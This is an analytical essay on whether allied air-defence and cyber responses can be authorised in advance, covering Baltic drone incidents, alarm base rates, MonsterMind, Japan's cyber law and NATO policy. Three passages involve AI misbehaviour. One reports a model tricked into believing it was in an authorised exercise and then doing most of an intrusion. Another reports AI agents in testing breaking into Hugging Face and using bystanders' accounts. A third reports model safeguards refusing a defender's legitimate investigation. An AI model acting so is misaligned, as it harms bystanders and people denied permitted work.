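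Policy languages express such permissions in a form that a computer can apply. *Faramesh* says that rules written in one existing language, Cedar, are fast to apply and open to formal analysis, so software can work out what they allow before a case arises. It criticises Cedar for lacking a way to coordinate several agents or let a person override them in real time. For allies, the analysis may be more useful than the speed. Before a mission, planners could load the rules of A, B and C, list the situations in which they conflict, and ask the governments to resolve those conflicts.

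Mavračić's *Boundary Crossing* applies machine-readable rules to coalition drones. In its invented scenario, three drones share information, but each carries its own state's rules of engagement. One finds a possible target near a boundary, 47 seconds after receiving new rules. Its "policy card" blocks the strike, locks the weapon and alerts the mission commander, while the other drones continue under their own rules. This puts the owner-of-the-weapon rule into software. It would keep a state's drone within that state's limits, but it would not by itself settle whose rules apply when one drone finds the target and another fires. Mavračić promotes a workshop for organisations that want to adopt the framework.

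Engineers have good reason to keep the check outside the AI model. Oktenli cites a cyberattack disclosed in November 2025, in which attackers persuaded an AI model that it was taking part in an authorised defensive exercise. The model then did most of the work of an intrusion against roughly thirty organisations. Attackers can't persuade a separate check anchored in hardware in this way. They could still fool it with false sensor data, and it would apply the missile rule to anything the classifier wrongly labelled a missile. It could also miss harm that builds up over many small steps, each permissible alone.

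A permission that depends on live data can also switch on and off too often. Another article for the Modern War Institute calls this "permission flapping". Suppose B's battery may fire automatically while its confidence in a track is at least 90 per cent. If the reading moves between 89 and 91, the permission switches on and off every few seconds. Engineers could prevent small changes from having this effect by withdrawing the permission below 90 and restoring it only after confidence has stayed above 95 for ten seconds. Allies would have to agree on both thresholds.

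The wording of national rules may be harder to settle than the software. "Hostile intent" is hard to encode, unlike "inside zone four", and two states may use the same word for different things. Just Security reported in July 2026 that there was no agreement even on what "autonomous weapons" means in American policy. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict* (Annett and Giordano, 2025) recommends a common vocabulary for the US military, its allies and its suppliers. It also recommends requiring immediate human approval for decisions to engage, and accepts some delay in exchange for better judgment. A state that followed this advice for every target would be in A's position when the fast missile arrived.

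### What a log can prove

After a mistaken shot, investigators would need a log of the version of each state's rules, the rule that decided the outcome, the sensor data, the time and the name of anyone who approved the shot. An entry that recorded only "strictest threshold applied" would not be enough. The log would also have to include shots that the system refused, because without those records allies would not learn about a missile that hit while the system waited for A.

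States may refuse to share such records because they reveal secret rules and sensor capabilities. Geopolitical Monitor suggests that each state keep its own log and publish a hash, a short code computed from the relevant entries. Changing even one character of an entry would produce a different code, and nobody can read the entry from the code. An agreed inspection body could then confirm that a record existed at the time and that nobody had altered it later.

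A matching code would not show that the record was true. If the battery that shot down the Tornado had kept such a log, it could have proved that the computer identified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, but investigators would still have had to read the classified data to find out why the computer was wrong. Allies would therefore need to agree in advance who may see the full records after an accident. That access will also affect who can establish legal responsibility.

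### What allies have tried so far

The navies of Australia, Britain and the United States have gone furthest in sharing control. According to Oktenli's *Allied Autonomy Is Creating a New Seam in Extended Deterrence* (Global Security Review, 2026), earlier exercises in their Maritime Big Play series showed that each could control the others' autonomous craft. In February 2026 more than 200 people tested about thirty autonomous capabilities off Australia's east coast, including a live strike by a one-way attack munition. These trials show that allies can pass control of a machine between them, but they do not show that the machine would then apply the right country's threshold.

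Oktenli wants allies to publish the levels of authority their systems may exercise, and to agree on one tested procedure for halting any coalition system. The halting procedure is easier to agree to, since a state can do so without revealing when it would fire. Publishing those levels would help partners plan, but he also warns that rivals could exploit visible differences between allies, and detailed public declarations would make those differences easier to find. Allies could instead share the details only among themselves.

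NATO Allied Command Transformation, which develops the alliance's future capabilities, says its Next Generation Targeting project will supply an automated targeting system with rules of engagement, the commander's intent and legal thresholds. The system is meant to reduce 10,000 potential targets to 1,000 priorities and to cut the time from information to decision by more than half, with human judgment as the final authority. The command scheduled experiments for June, September and October 2026. Its public description of the project does not specify whose legal thresholds the system will use when members differ.

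Allies would need to test even a perfect set of shared rules on each ally's own equipment. Eurasia Review's *Allies Can Share The Same Military AI And Still Get Different Decisions* cites an experiment by Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, in which a language model answered the same prompt 1,000 times with its random variation turned off. It produced 80 different completions because of how the software grouped its calculations. After the researchers changed those calculations, all 1,000 matched. The experiment involved text, not weapons, and different wording does not always mean a different decision. The article also gives a more relevant but hypothetical example, in which two allied computers wait for the same confirmation. One receives it before its deadline, while the other, under a heavier load, runs out of time and follows a fallback rule.

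Coalition exercises could test for this by replaying the same recording of a missile on every ally's system while varying the computer load and the approval time. In the example, A's approval would allow a launch at 17 seconds but not at 20, so a small delay in one country's computer could leave the base undefended. The exercise should also include a friendly jet that the software has wrongly labelled a missile. Otherwise the allies might choose the rule that permits firing most readily, because the test would not show the risk of shooting down friendly aircraft.

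## How should a system respond when it cannot tell what has happened?

When a system cannot tell what has happened, it should take only steps that people can reverse, such as tracking and warning, unless an object is likely enough to be dangerous to justify destroying it. The system should not strike back until somebody has established who sent the object. NATO jets shot down drones over Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania in 2026 while the drones' origin was still uncertain. Officers and pilots made those decisions, but an automated defence would have to work from the same incomplete evidence.

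### Destroying a drone without knowing who sent it

On 19 May 2026 Latvia warned Estonia of an approaching drone, and Estonian radar then detected it (Pala and Bir, 2026, *NATO confirms Romanian fighter jet shot down drone over Estonian airspace*). The drone crossed from Russia at about noon. A Romanian F-16 on a training flight destroyed it with a single missile at 12:14 (Hallam, 2026, *NATO planes down suspected Ukrainian drone over Estonia*). Estonia's military said that Russia had been jamming GPS signals (drowning them out) and spoofing them (replacing them with false ones).

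Pevkur, the Estonian defence minister, said the drone's trajectory had decided the matter and that the drone was "most probably" meant for a Russian target, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A NATO fighter jet shoots down a Ukrainian drone over Estonia* (2026). Ukraine apologised the same day. The drone was dangerous whatever Ukraine intended, because a stray drone with explosives can kill people wherever it comes down.

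A French Rafale shot down another drone over Latvia on 8 June. *French jet on NATO mission shoots down drone in Latvian airspace* (Sytas and Laizans, 2026) reported that the Latvian army blamed Russian electronic warfare for the drone's arrival but did not say who had launched it. By September, Reuters was describing both this drone and one that jets on the NATO mission had destroyed over Latvia in August as stray Ukrainian drones.

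The origin of the drone over Lithuania on 15 September is less clear. It entered from Belarus after midnight and stayed for about half an hour before an Italian Eurofighter shot it down near Pratkūnai. The Italian defence minister said it "most probably" came from Russia. His Lithuanian counterpart, Robertas Kaunas, said only an examination of the debris would show whether it was Russian and possibly a provocation, or another country's (Sytas and Laizans, *Italian NATO jet downs drone in Lithuania*, 2026). The next day he urged people to wait for the investigators' conclusions (Lrytas, *Kaunas is the ongoing investigation into the downed drone*, 2026). A Ukrainian military source thought the debris in photographs might be Russian (kl.lt, *Ukrainos šaltinis*), but Ukraine had an interest in that conclusion.

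To shoot down the object, the allies had to establish that it was a drone, that it might hurt someone and that they could destroy it safely. To retaliate, they would have had to establish who was responsible, and the drone's origin was only part of that. If Russian jamming had pushed a Ukrainian drone off course, investigators would also have to determine whether Russia meant to send it into Lithuania or was only protecting a port. Kyiv says that Russia deliberately redirects Ukrainian drones, but a drone steered into Lithuania could leave the same wreckage as one that lost its way.

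Lithuania responded to Belarus before those questions were answered. Süddeutsche Zeitung's *Nato-Kampfjets schießen Drohne ab* reported that Lithuania planned to send Minsk a diplomatic note. The drone's route was enough evidence to justify a protest, but it would have been weak grounds for an attack.

### Three first accounts and what came later

On 15 November 2022, during a large Russian missile attack on Ukraine, a missile killed two men at a grain-drying plant in Przewodów, a Polish village near the Ukrainian border. The Associated Press, citing an American intelligence official, first reported that Russian missiles had crossed into Poland. The Polish foreign ministry described the missile as Russian-made. The next day Poland's president, Andrzej Duda, and NATO's secretary general, Jens Stoltenberg, said it was probably a Ukrainian air-defence missile that had gone astray. In 2023 the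 newspaper Rzeczpospolita reported that experts working for Polish prosecutors had reached the same conclusion.

Both Russia and Ukraine use the Soviet-designed S-300 missile, so the missile's type did not show who had fired it. A day's delay let the allies compare tracking data with the wreckage. A system with standing permission to strike the launcher of any missile that hit allied soil would have attacked a Ukrainian battery defending against the Russian raid, if it had traced the trajectory correctly. If it had instead inferred who fired the missile from its type and the raid in progress, it would have attacked Russia.

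About twenty Russian drones entered Poland on the night of 9 September 2025, and early reports said that one of them had wrecked the roof of a house in Wyryki, in the east of the country. A week later Rzeczpospolita reported that a faulty missile from a Polish F-16 had hit the house, and Tomasz Siemoniak, the minister responsible for the security services, said the evidence pointed that way. The prime minister, Donald Tusk, still held Russia responsible because the drones were the reason for the shot. An automated system that treated the damaged house as a sign of a heavier attack would have escalated in response to its own side's missile. Poland had not retaliated for the house, so it only had to correct the earlier account.

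The Russian fighters over Estonia that month posed the opposite problem, because everyone knew what they were. Russia said the three MiG-31s had stayed over neutral waters, but NATO accepted Estonia's account that they had entered Estonian airspace. Whether Moscow had ordered the incursion remained in dispute. Rutte later said commanders had seen no immediate threat. The Italian jets escorted the MiGs out without any deaths, and Estonia took the matter to the other allies.

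Jaak Tarien, a former commander of Estonia's air force, defended that choice in an interview that ČT24 republished. He said the escorts had made it clear that any dangerous move would bring a military reaction, and had resolved the incident without force. The encounter gave the Russian crews a chance to leave and so show that they did not intend to attack, and firing a missile would have taken away that chance.

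### How far to trust an alarm

An alarm is less reliable when few of the objects in the sky are hostile, as with Patriot in 2003. The figures below are for a hypothetical classifier that catches 95 per cent of hostile objects and raises a false alarm for 3 per cent of harmless ones.

| Among 1,000 unknown tracks | If 2% are hostile | If half are hostile |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile tracks | 20 | 500 |
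| Correct alarms | 19 | 475 |
| Harmless tracks | 980 | 500 |
| False alarms | About 29 | 15 |
| Chance that an alarm is right | About 39% | About 97% |

The software is identical in both columns, but the first column resembles peacetime and the second resembles war. Tarien similarly said that a lone unidentified drone is much harder to deal with while civilian aircraft are flying than in a war with the airspace closed.

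Lithuania already takes into account where an object comes from. Jauns.lv's *Lietuvas premjers Sinkevičs paziņo, no kurienes bija ielidojis Lietuvā eksplodējušais drons* reports that a Ukrainian drone carrying explosives arrived from the direction of Poland on 18 October, and that the prime minister, Mindaugas Sinkevičius, admitted that the authorities do not automatically treat objects from a friendly country as threats. This is sensible on average, since few threats come from Poland. But it gives an attacker a reason to route a drone through a friendly country, and each drone that gets through this way makes the assumption less accurate.

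A second ally's agreement may add little evidence if its system makes the same mistakes as the first, as two Patriot batteries reportedly did in 2003. Suppose the second ally runs similar software on the same radar feed and repeats all 19 correct alarms and nine in ten of the 29 false ones. The chance that an alarm is right, given that both allies agree, is then 42 per cent, up from 39 per cent with one ally. If the second ally instead uses a thermal camera that is equally accurate but makes unrelated mistakes, it would confirm about 18 of the correct alarms and only one of the false ones, which raises the chance to 95 per cent.

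In October the most useful independent evidence came from residents who heard the drone. Lithuanian radar first detected it at 5:47 a.m., 30 to 40 kilometres inside Poland, and it crossed the border at 6:02. Its average speed was therefore 120 to 160 kilometres an hour, which a light aircraft could also fly. The defence minister said that officials decided on a visual check only after residents reported the sound of a drone. Independent sensors can also disagree. Defence24's *Ukrainian drone in Lithuania. It 'flew in from Poland'* reports that Polish officials said their radars did not confirm the crossing, while Lithuania stood by its own data. A shared system should preserve such a disagreement and pass it on to an officer, because averaging the two reports into a medium level of confidence would hide it.

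Error rates from tests apply only to objects like those in the tests. The Baltic radars also pick up birds and smugglers' balloons. Andrius Kubilius, the EU's defence commissioner, described a night in September when a flock of birds set off a drone alarm (Lrytas, *Kubilius urges Lithuania to prepare for more than just isolated drones*, 2026). Engineers can add birds and balloons to the training data, but not a type of drone that nobody has seen before.

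An enemy also tries to make the classifier perform worse than it did in tests. Russian Geran attack drones often carry sensors that detect a searchlight or targeting laser and trigger evasive turns and dives, according to *Options for a NATO Multinational Drone-Interception Squadron*, Justin Bronk's paper for the British defence think tank RUSI. Decoys make cheap objects look dangerous. Suppose such tricks cut the classifier's detection rate from 95 to 60 per cent and raised its false alarm rate from 3 to 10 per cent. If 2 per cent of tracks were hostile, only 11 per cent of alarms would be correct, and the system would miss 40 per cent of attackers. Its display might still show a 39 per cent chance that an alarm was correct, the figure calculated from the original test rates.

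An AI-enabled system needs a way to report that an object is unlike anything in its training data, separately from its estimate of how dangerous the object is. A classifier that must choose between "drone" and "aircraft" will label a balloon as one or the other.

### When the odds justify a shot

No single level of confidence is right for every shot. Let *p* be the probability that the object is hostile, *W* the cost of a wrong shot and *M* the cost of a missed attack. Firing carries an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *W*, and holding fire carries an expected cost of *p* × *M*. Firing is the better choice when *p* × *M* is larger than (1 − *p*) × *W*, which rearranges to:

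***p* > *W* / (*W* + *M*)**

For the Baltic drones, "hostile" has to mean dangerous, because a stray Ukrainian warhead does as much damage as a Russian one. The figures in the next table are invented, including the assumption that a wrong shot kills two people in a light aircraft.

| Situation | Expected deaths if nobody fires at a real threat | Confidence needed to fire |
|---|---|---|
| Lone drone over farmland | 0.01 | 99.5% |
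| Drone heading for a crowded building | 10 | 17% |
| Missile about to hit a warship | 40 | 5% |

An alarm that is right 39 per cent of the time would justify firing to protect the building or the ship, but not over the farmland. The first row probably overstates the harm from a mistake, because many harmless tracks are birds or balloons. If only one wrong shot in ten hit an occupied aircraft, the confidence needed to fire over farmland would fall to 95 per cent, which is still high.

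Lithuanian leaders have been arguing about such a case. In October, Italian jets tracked a drone on radar but did not fire because fog and cloud kept the pilots from seeing it. Peacetime rules require visual identification as well as radar tracking, according to Daily Baltic's *Lithuania could not shoot down suspected drone without visual identification* (2026). The drone exploded in the north of the country, and debris dented the door of a moving car but injured no one, according to Anews' *Italian NATO jets scrambled after drone enters Lithuanian airspace, damages car* (2026).

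Sinkevičius then began consultations with NATO on revising the procedures and said Lithuania would examine whether it could act on radar alone (Anews' *Lithuania seeks changes to NATO drone interception rules* (2026)). President Gitanas Nausėda warned against firing without visual certainty, because if there was even a small chance that the object was an aircraft out of contact with air traffic control, firing could lead to something irreversible (Daily Baltic's *Nausėda warns against shooting down drones identified only by radar* (2026)). Light aircraft quite often fly without a flight plan or radio contact, according to Giedrius Premeneckas, a senior officer, so silence is weak evidence of a threat, as it was with the Tornado in 2003.

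Nausėda's caution could be right for a slow object over fields in fog, and the prime minister's impatience could be right for one heading for a town or a power station. A rule could require visual identification by default but allow a radar-guided shot if the object threatens many people and an independent sensor, such as a thermal camera or a line of microphones, also indicates a drone.

The simple formula leaves out the danger from the shot itself. If *D* is the expected harm from falling wreckage and stray missiles, firing is better only when *p* × *M* exceeds (1 − *p*) × *W* + *D*. When *D* is larger than *M*, firing is not justified even if the object is certainly a drone. On 11 November 2026 NATO jets identified a drone near Kaunas and at first held fire because it was over an urban area. A system that considered only the target's identity would have fired there. *NATO jets fail twice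 to shoot down drone over Lithuania* (Daily Baltic, 2026) reported that the jets later tried twice to destroy the drone and failed, and that searchers found the remains of a missile in Biržai district. The drone flew on into Latvia.

The defenders can also keep collecting evidence while the object is far from anything it could hurt. They need to apply the rule only at the last moment when a safe shot is still possible. For a missile, that moment comes almost at once, but a drone might spend half an hour over forest before it reaches a city. The defenders can use that time to look again, as long as they decide before the drone is close enough for its wreckage to fall on houses.

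### A graded response

A system therefore needs more choices than firing and doing nothing. The table lists six steps in rough order of the harm a mistake could cause.

| Step | What somebody must establish | Harm if it is a mistake | Can commanders authorise it beforehand? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watch | That there is a track | Wasted attention | Yes, for any track |
| Warn the public | That there may be a danger | Disruption, and people who ignore later warnings | Yes, on weak evidence |
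| Escort | That the object needs a closer look | Fuel, flying hours and a risk of collision | Yes, though pilots do the manoeuvring |
| Jam | That it is a drone and where it may go next | A diverted drone or disrupted navigation | Only within set places, frequencies and times |
| Destroy the object | That it is dangerous, and that a shot is safer than waiting | Deaths in the air or on the ground | For narrow classes of uncrewed target |
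| Strike its source | Who sent it, and whether they meant to | War with the wrong country, or a wider war with the right one | No, outside a war already under way |

Estonia used the lower steps on 1 September, when radar detected about a dozen drones near its border during a Ukrainian attack on western Russia. As one headed for the city of Narva, the authorities warned the public, activated ground-based air defences and sent up Turkish fighter jets. That drone turned back before the border. Another then entered south-eastern Estonia, and the jets did not fire at it either, according to Myronyshena (2026), in *Estonia, Romania report drone incursions amid Russian and Ukrainian aerial attacks*. Neither drone crashed in Estonia. Machines could carry out most of that sequence while people kept the decision to fire.

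A warning needs little evidence because a false one usually does limited harm. The Latvian National Armed Forces send alerts to mobile phones early, since objects can change course quickly. But the harm from false warnings adds up. On the night of 11 November, restrictions at Vilnius airport affected three flights and 465 passengers, according to the Latvian news site Press.lv. People would also soon ignore a system that sent an alert for every flock of birds. Lithuania uses alert levels to limit these harms. In September it issued a yellow alert instead of a red one because the military judged that people should prepare but that a strike was not imminent (Daily Baltic, *NATO fighters destroy drone over Kaišiadorys district*, 2026).

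Jamming may send an armed drone somewhere more dangerous, even though it looks like a mild step. Estonia, Latvia and Ukraine all blame Russian jamming for the Baltic incidents, in which armed drones entered NATO countries. If Lithuania jammed a drone over empty land, the drone might crash there or turn towards Vilnius. Standing permission to jam should therefore depend on how that type of drone behaves without a signal and on where airliners are flying. If the type is unknown, an officer should decide whether to jam.

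Commanders can authorise a system in advance to destroy an object if the object belongs to a class that never carries people, the sensors can recognise that class in the conditions at the time, and the wreckage has somewhere safe to fall. A ballistic missile that several radars have tracked since launch easily meets the first two conditions. The October drone did not meet the second because of the fog, so the permission would have lapsed, and the system would have kept tracking the drone and issuing warnings while calling an officer.

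The case against automatically striking the source of an attack follows from the firing rule. Delaying retaliation usually does little harm, because the attacker will still be there later. A mistaken strike could start a war. If that mistake is 1,000 times as harmful as the delay, the attacker's identity has to be at least 99.9 per cent certain, and no radar track provides that. Attribution is often easier during a war, so an army might let a machine return fire at a battery that is shelling it. Przewodów shows why that permission should not extend across a border into a country that is at war with somebody else. Attribution is harder still for a cyberattack, because intruders can work through other people's computers.

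A response need not go through every one of these steps in order. A missile seconds from a ship may justify firing at once, and a Russian fighter may never receive more than an escort. If communications fail or time runs out in peacetime, the sensible default is to keep watching an unidentified object and warning it.

### Does hesitation invite probing?

An attacker who learns that NATO holds fire in fog can send drones in fog. Bronk similarly argues that Moscow could easily adapt to an interceptor squadron that caught only propeller-driven drones by launching at night, in bad weather and with jet-powered models. Repeated incursions that draw no fire might also show Russian planners where the radars are and how long the allies take to react.

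Faster drones make the objection stronger. In October 53 minutes passed between the first radar detection and the decision to send up fighters. Bronk gives the jet-powered Geran-4 a cruising speed of 350 to 500 kilometres an hour, so it could cover about 310 kilometres in that time even at the lower speed. The October wreckage lay a little over 200 kilometres from the Polish border. A jet-powered drone on the same route could have arrived before anyone ordered a fighter to take off, although its speed might have aroused suspicion sooner.

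Firing more readily would not end the probing, though, and would give an attacker another way to test the defences. A country that can divert drones by jamming could push a few towards an airport on a busy evening and wait for the defenders to hit something other than the drones. Even successful shots use up missiles and fighter flying hours. Ukraine's F-16s have shot down well over 1,000 attack drones since 2024, and Bronk reports that its air force now faces serious missile shortages and maintenance backlogs.

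The better response to probing is to identify the object sooner. Bronk proposes a multinational squadron of armed two-seat jet trainers, with one crew member flying while the other searches with a thermal sensor. Such a crew might have found the October drone sooner, though thick cloud can block thermal sensors too. Lithuania plans an integrated airspace surveillance system by the end of 2027. An unnecessary flight does far less harm than a mistaken shot, so the authorities could also have saved time in October by launching the fighters when radar first picked up the object.

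Restraint also need not look weak. Rutte argued in 2025 that an alliance confident of its strength could keep its response to Russian jets measured, according to Avionews. His argument works best for isolated incursions that hurt nobody. Tarien wanted a fast and flexible way to respond if incidents kept recurring and were clearly meant to provoke. After investigating such a pattern, governments could respond with sanctions or more air defences. If drones began to kill people regularly, the expected harm from a missed attack would rise, so shooting one down would require less confidence. Striking the country behind them would still require as much proof as before.

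## Can a response to a cyberattack be authorised in advance?

An organisation can authorise software in advance to block an attack on its own network, because its staff can usually reverse a mistake quickly. Letting software disable a server elsewhere is much riskier, since the server often belongs to a bystander in a country that has nothing to do with the attack. Japan has given its police and armed forces the power to disable such servers, but officials make the decision. To retaliate against a state automatically, software would have to establish who was responsible. In a major attack in July 2026, nobody established this until nine days after the attack began.

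### Blocking, disabling and retaliating

Blocking is the easiest response to automate. Software compares logins and connections with known methods of attack and with normal activity on the network. If something looks suspicious enough, it can drop the connection, cancel a stolen password or cut a computer off from the network. When real attacks are rare, most alarms will be false, as with radar in peacetime. A wrong block could keep a hospital's doctors out of their patients' records. The hospital can limit this harm by listing the machines that only a person may disconnect, and by making each block expire after, say, 30 minutes unless somebody renews it.

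The network owner's consent separates blocking from more aggressive responses. The White House's *U.S. Cyber Operations Policy*, a secret directive from 2012 that later became public, defined network defence as protective work that owners do on their own networks or allow others to do there. By this definition, a government could defend an ally's network if the ally agreed. It set stricter rules for defensive operations meant to affect computers outside the US government's networks.

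To disable a server elsewhere, software would have to find the machine sending the attack or its instructions, get into it (usually without the owner's permission), and delete or stop the malicious program. An address is often easy to find, but it may identify only the last machine in a chain. In *Meet MonsterMind, the NSA Bot That Could Wage Cyberwar Autonomously*, Zetter (2014) explains that a foreign attacker would probably work through a botnet (a network of hacked computers) or through another government's machines. The cryptographer Matt Blaze told her that "pretty much all attacks" pass through innocent users' systems.

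Other people may also rely on the server. When Microsoft took down two botnets, it disabled thousands of internet domains that had nothing to do with them. Before software disables a server, somebody has to find out what else depends on it, which is rarely visible from outside.

Disabling the server is also less urgent once the defender has blocked the attack on its own network, because doing so then mainly protects other victims or prevents another attempt. A flood of traffic is harder to block because it can fill the defender's connection before the defender's software can reject it, but the internet provider can often filter it out earlier.

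Automated retaliation would need a list that pairs kinds of attack with prepared responses, and a trigger that specifies a state. The software could use only the access people had already gained to that state's networks. The White House acknowledged that preparing an operation against a particular target can take considerable time and effort. A state that had prepared only a way to shut down a rival's port might therefore respond to the theft of files by closing the port, a far more serious act.

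### What Snowden said about MonsterMind

In 2014 Edward Snowden, the former contractor who had leaked documents from the US National Security Agency (NSA), told James Bamford of Wired about a programme called MonsterMind. Salon's *Edward Snowden's latest secrets* (2014) quotes Bamford's account of the software, which would watch internet traffic for signs of a foreign attack, block the attack automatically, and then "automatically fire back, with no human involvement".

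Snowden objected that attackers often route their traffic through innocent countries and can disguise its origin. Somebody in China could make an attack appear to come from Russia, he said, and the United States might end up "shooting back at a Russian hospital". Better tracing would help with the disguise, but if the attacker had hacked a hospital's computer and routed the attack through it, even a perfectly accurate trace would lead to the hospital.

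Little of this account has official confirmation. The Christian Science Monitor's *NSA planned automated cyberwarfare program* reported that Snowden described MonsterMind as "in the works" and that the NSA declined to discuss specifics. Zetter wrote that it was unclear whether MonsterMind existed. She is also more cautious than Bamford about the counterstrike, saying only that the system could one day be designed to return fire. Snowden did not specify whether the system would disable the attacking computer or only the malicious tools on it.

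Leaked documents describe a related NSA system called TUTELAGE. NSA's *TUTELAGE 411* (2015), a presentation from 2011, covers alerts about other parties' attacks and ways to redirect and exploit them, according to its archive entry. According to Packet Storm's *NSA Hijacked Existing Malware To Spy On N. Korea*, the system monitors traffic to and from American military networks, and the agency can block an attack or divert it to a false target for study. These accounts make the defensive part of Snowden's description more believable, but they are not evidence that software struck foreign computers by itself.

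The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, was openly pursuing something similar. Zetter describes Plan X, a five-year, $110 million programme that aimed to map the entire internet and let the military launch very fast attacks from pre-programmed scenarios. The Washington Post had reported that such a system would be able to detect a threat and respond autonomously. These accounts describe research goals and don't show that DARPA achieved them.

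Snowden also argued that MonsterMind would violate Americans' privacy, because the NSA would have to intercept all traffic coming in from abroad to find the attacks.

### Who could approve a strike under American rules

The 2012 directive allowed fast action outside American networks but gave the authority to senior officials. The president had to approve any operation that was reasonably likely to have "significant consequences", such as deaths, serious damage to property, retaliation against the United States or serious harm to its foreign policy. The government also had to obtain the consent of countries where it expected effects, except in self-defence, in military action the president had approved, or under a special presidential exception.

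If there was no time to reach the president, the Secretary of Defense could order an "Emergency Cyber Action". The conditions were strict:

- the action had to be necessary in self-defence, to prevent imminent deaths or damage of lasting national importance;
- blocking and law enforcement had to be insufficient or too slow;
- significant consequences had to be unlikely;
- the action had to be non-lethal and no larger or longer than necessary.

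This is a pre-authorisation, but it went to a cabinet minister. Software could check some of the conditions, such as how long an action had lasted. It would have difficulty predicting whether disabling a server in another country would cause a diplomatic crisis, which was part of the test for significant consequences.

President Trump rescinded the directive in August 2018. According to WorkScoop, a White House official said the replacement was much quicker and gave more authority to the people who needed to make decisions about offensive operations. The official was describing faster human approval, not automatic action.

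In August 2026, the White House announced in *President Donald J. Trump Expands Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* that private companies could help conduct cyber operations against foreign criminal groups under the government's direction and control. *Navigating the New Presidential Memorandum on Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime*, an analysis by the law firm Wiley, says that the government must give express written approval before any operation that affects other computers. A company therefore can't set its software to strike back automatically whenever its clients are attacked.

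### Japan's law

Japan's parliament passed active cyber defence legislation on 16 May 2025. *New Legislation Signals Japan’s Shift to “Active” Cyber Defense* describes it as a change from a passive approach to one that tries to pre-empt attacks. The main law is called the Cyber Response Capabilities Enhancement Act in English (Onodera, Tanaka and colleagues, 2026, in *Cybersecurity 2026*), and a companion act amends existing laws.

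Japan's police and its military, the Self-Defense Forces, may neutralise a server that threatens a serious attack. For example, they can delete harmful programs from it once they detect signs of the coming attack, according to Jiji Press' *Japan to Begin Active Cyber Defense Operations in Oct* (2026). The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *Japan’s New Active Cyber Defense Law* adds that they may do so only when necessary to prevent or reduce a serious incident. Officials must therefore judge both what an attacker is about to do and which computer the attacker is using.

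Under Japan's new cybersecurity law, an oversight commission must normally approve an operation beforehand. When a case is too urgent to wait for approval, officers may act first and notify the commission afterwards. The police must consult the foreign minister before acting against a server abroad, and the Self-Defense Forces need an order from the prime minister. The emergency rule removes the commission's prior check, but an official still decides to act. The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *Japan’s New Cybersecurity Law Signals More Offensive Posture* says it is unclear how effective and independent the commission will be. If officers treat most cases as urgent, the commission will mainly review operations they have already carried out.

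The cabinet decided in March 2026 that officers could begin operations on 1 October. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law expected the authorities to be able to neutralise servers within a year and a half of the law, and to use communications data to find threats within two and a half years. Officers may therefore have the power to disable a server up to a year before they have all the monitoring meant to help them find the right one.

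That monitoring has drawn an objection similar to Snowden's, because Japan's constitution protects the secrecy of communications. The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada says the law limits analysis to metadata, such as addresses and connection times, from cross-border traffic. Metadata can help officers trace an attack to a server, but it may not show whether a hospital uses the same server.

### Why NATO has no automatic cyber counterstrike

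NATO defends its own networks but relies on its members for operations against other networks. At the 2018 Brussels summit, allied leaders agreed to use "sovereign cyber effects, provided voluntarily by Allies" in the alliance's operations, under strong political oversight. For example, a NATO commander might ask for an enemy's air-defence network to be disabled for two hours. A member with access to that network can then offer to do it with its own staff and tools, under its own law, without having to tell the other allies how it got in.

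In the Baltic air defence mission, by contrast, governments have placed jets under NATO's direction and reportedly given SACEUR authority to order fire. Governments are likely to be more reluctant to commit a cyber tool in advance. A fighter can fly again, but a rival may close the weakness that a cyber tool exploits as soon as somebody uses the tool. The ally that owns the tool may also be using the same weakness to spy and prefer to keep it secret.

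An automatic allied counterstrike would need at least one member to make a standing offer to act against a specific kind of target. If that member withdrew the offer or lost access to the target, the counterstrike would fail. Members also need to warn each other before they act, because one ally could disable a server that another is using to watch the attackers. Such warnings are difficult if each member keeps its operations secret.

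The allies have no common trigger either. The 2018 declaration recognises attribution as a sovereign national prerogative, so each government decides for itself whom to blame. Allied leaders have also said that the North Atlantic Council would decide case by case whether a cyberattack activates the alliance's promise of collective defence.

Allies could share automatic blocking more easily. If Estonia finds an address sending malicious traffic, it can pass the address to the others, and each can block it under its own rules. But a mistake could spread to all 32 members. If Estonia wrongly listed an address that a large cloud company uses, the allies' software might cut off hospitals and ministries across the alliance. Each member could reduce this risk by checking shared addresses against a list of its essential services.

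### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. OpenAI says in its August report that the attack was an unintended by-product of the agents' attempts to solve the tests. METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 700 agents took part.

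| Date in July | What happened | What a counterstrike could have hit |
|---|---|---|
| 11–13 | The agents compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems | Accounts and machines of uninvolved people, or Hugging Face's own public pages |
| 16 | Hugging Face disclosed the attack and said it had removed the intruders | The same places, with no attack left to stop |
| 19 | An alert at OpenAI revealed suspicious activity, with no apparent link to Hugging Face | The same places |
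| 20 | OpenAI found evidence that its agents were probably responsible | OpenAI's research computers |

The attack affected at least two bystanders. From 9 to 13 July the agents stored files in an account belonging to a user of another online service, which OpenAI does not name. They also took over a container (a separate compartment for running software) that a customer was renting from the cloud company Modal, and used it as a base for working inside Hugging Face. OpenAI reports no wider harm to the unnamed service, and Modal said its platform was not compromised. An automatic counterstrike on the apparent source of the attack could have deleted the customer's work or disrupted other users.

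A counterstrike might not have stopped the attack either. Hugging Face said in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that the attackers' control system moved itself between public services. Software that disabled one service might have had to chase the agents across several more. The company wrote on Thursday 16 July that it had detected the intrusion "earlier this week", so a counterstrike triggered by that detection would probably have come when the attack was almost over.

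Hugging Face had more success with defensive measures on its own network. It used AI to pick out suspicious signals, then closed the weakness, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials, without knowing which model was behind the attack. But safeguards on the commercial AI models it first tried for analysing the attack blocked its requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so the company switched to a model it could run on its own computers. Anyone who relies on AI for automated defence should test it on real attack records beforehand, because a supplier's safeguards could stop it from working during an attack.

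The two companies solved the attribution problem by comparing records. On 20 July OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files it had preserved from the account at the unnamed service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after the attack, and that its own investigation had turned up the same account and the name of an OpenAI server. Neither company's records would have been as convincing alone. The server name, for example, could have been a decoy or have belonged to another hacked machine.

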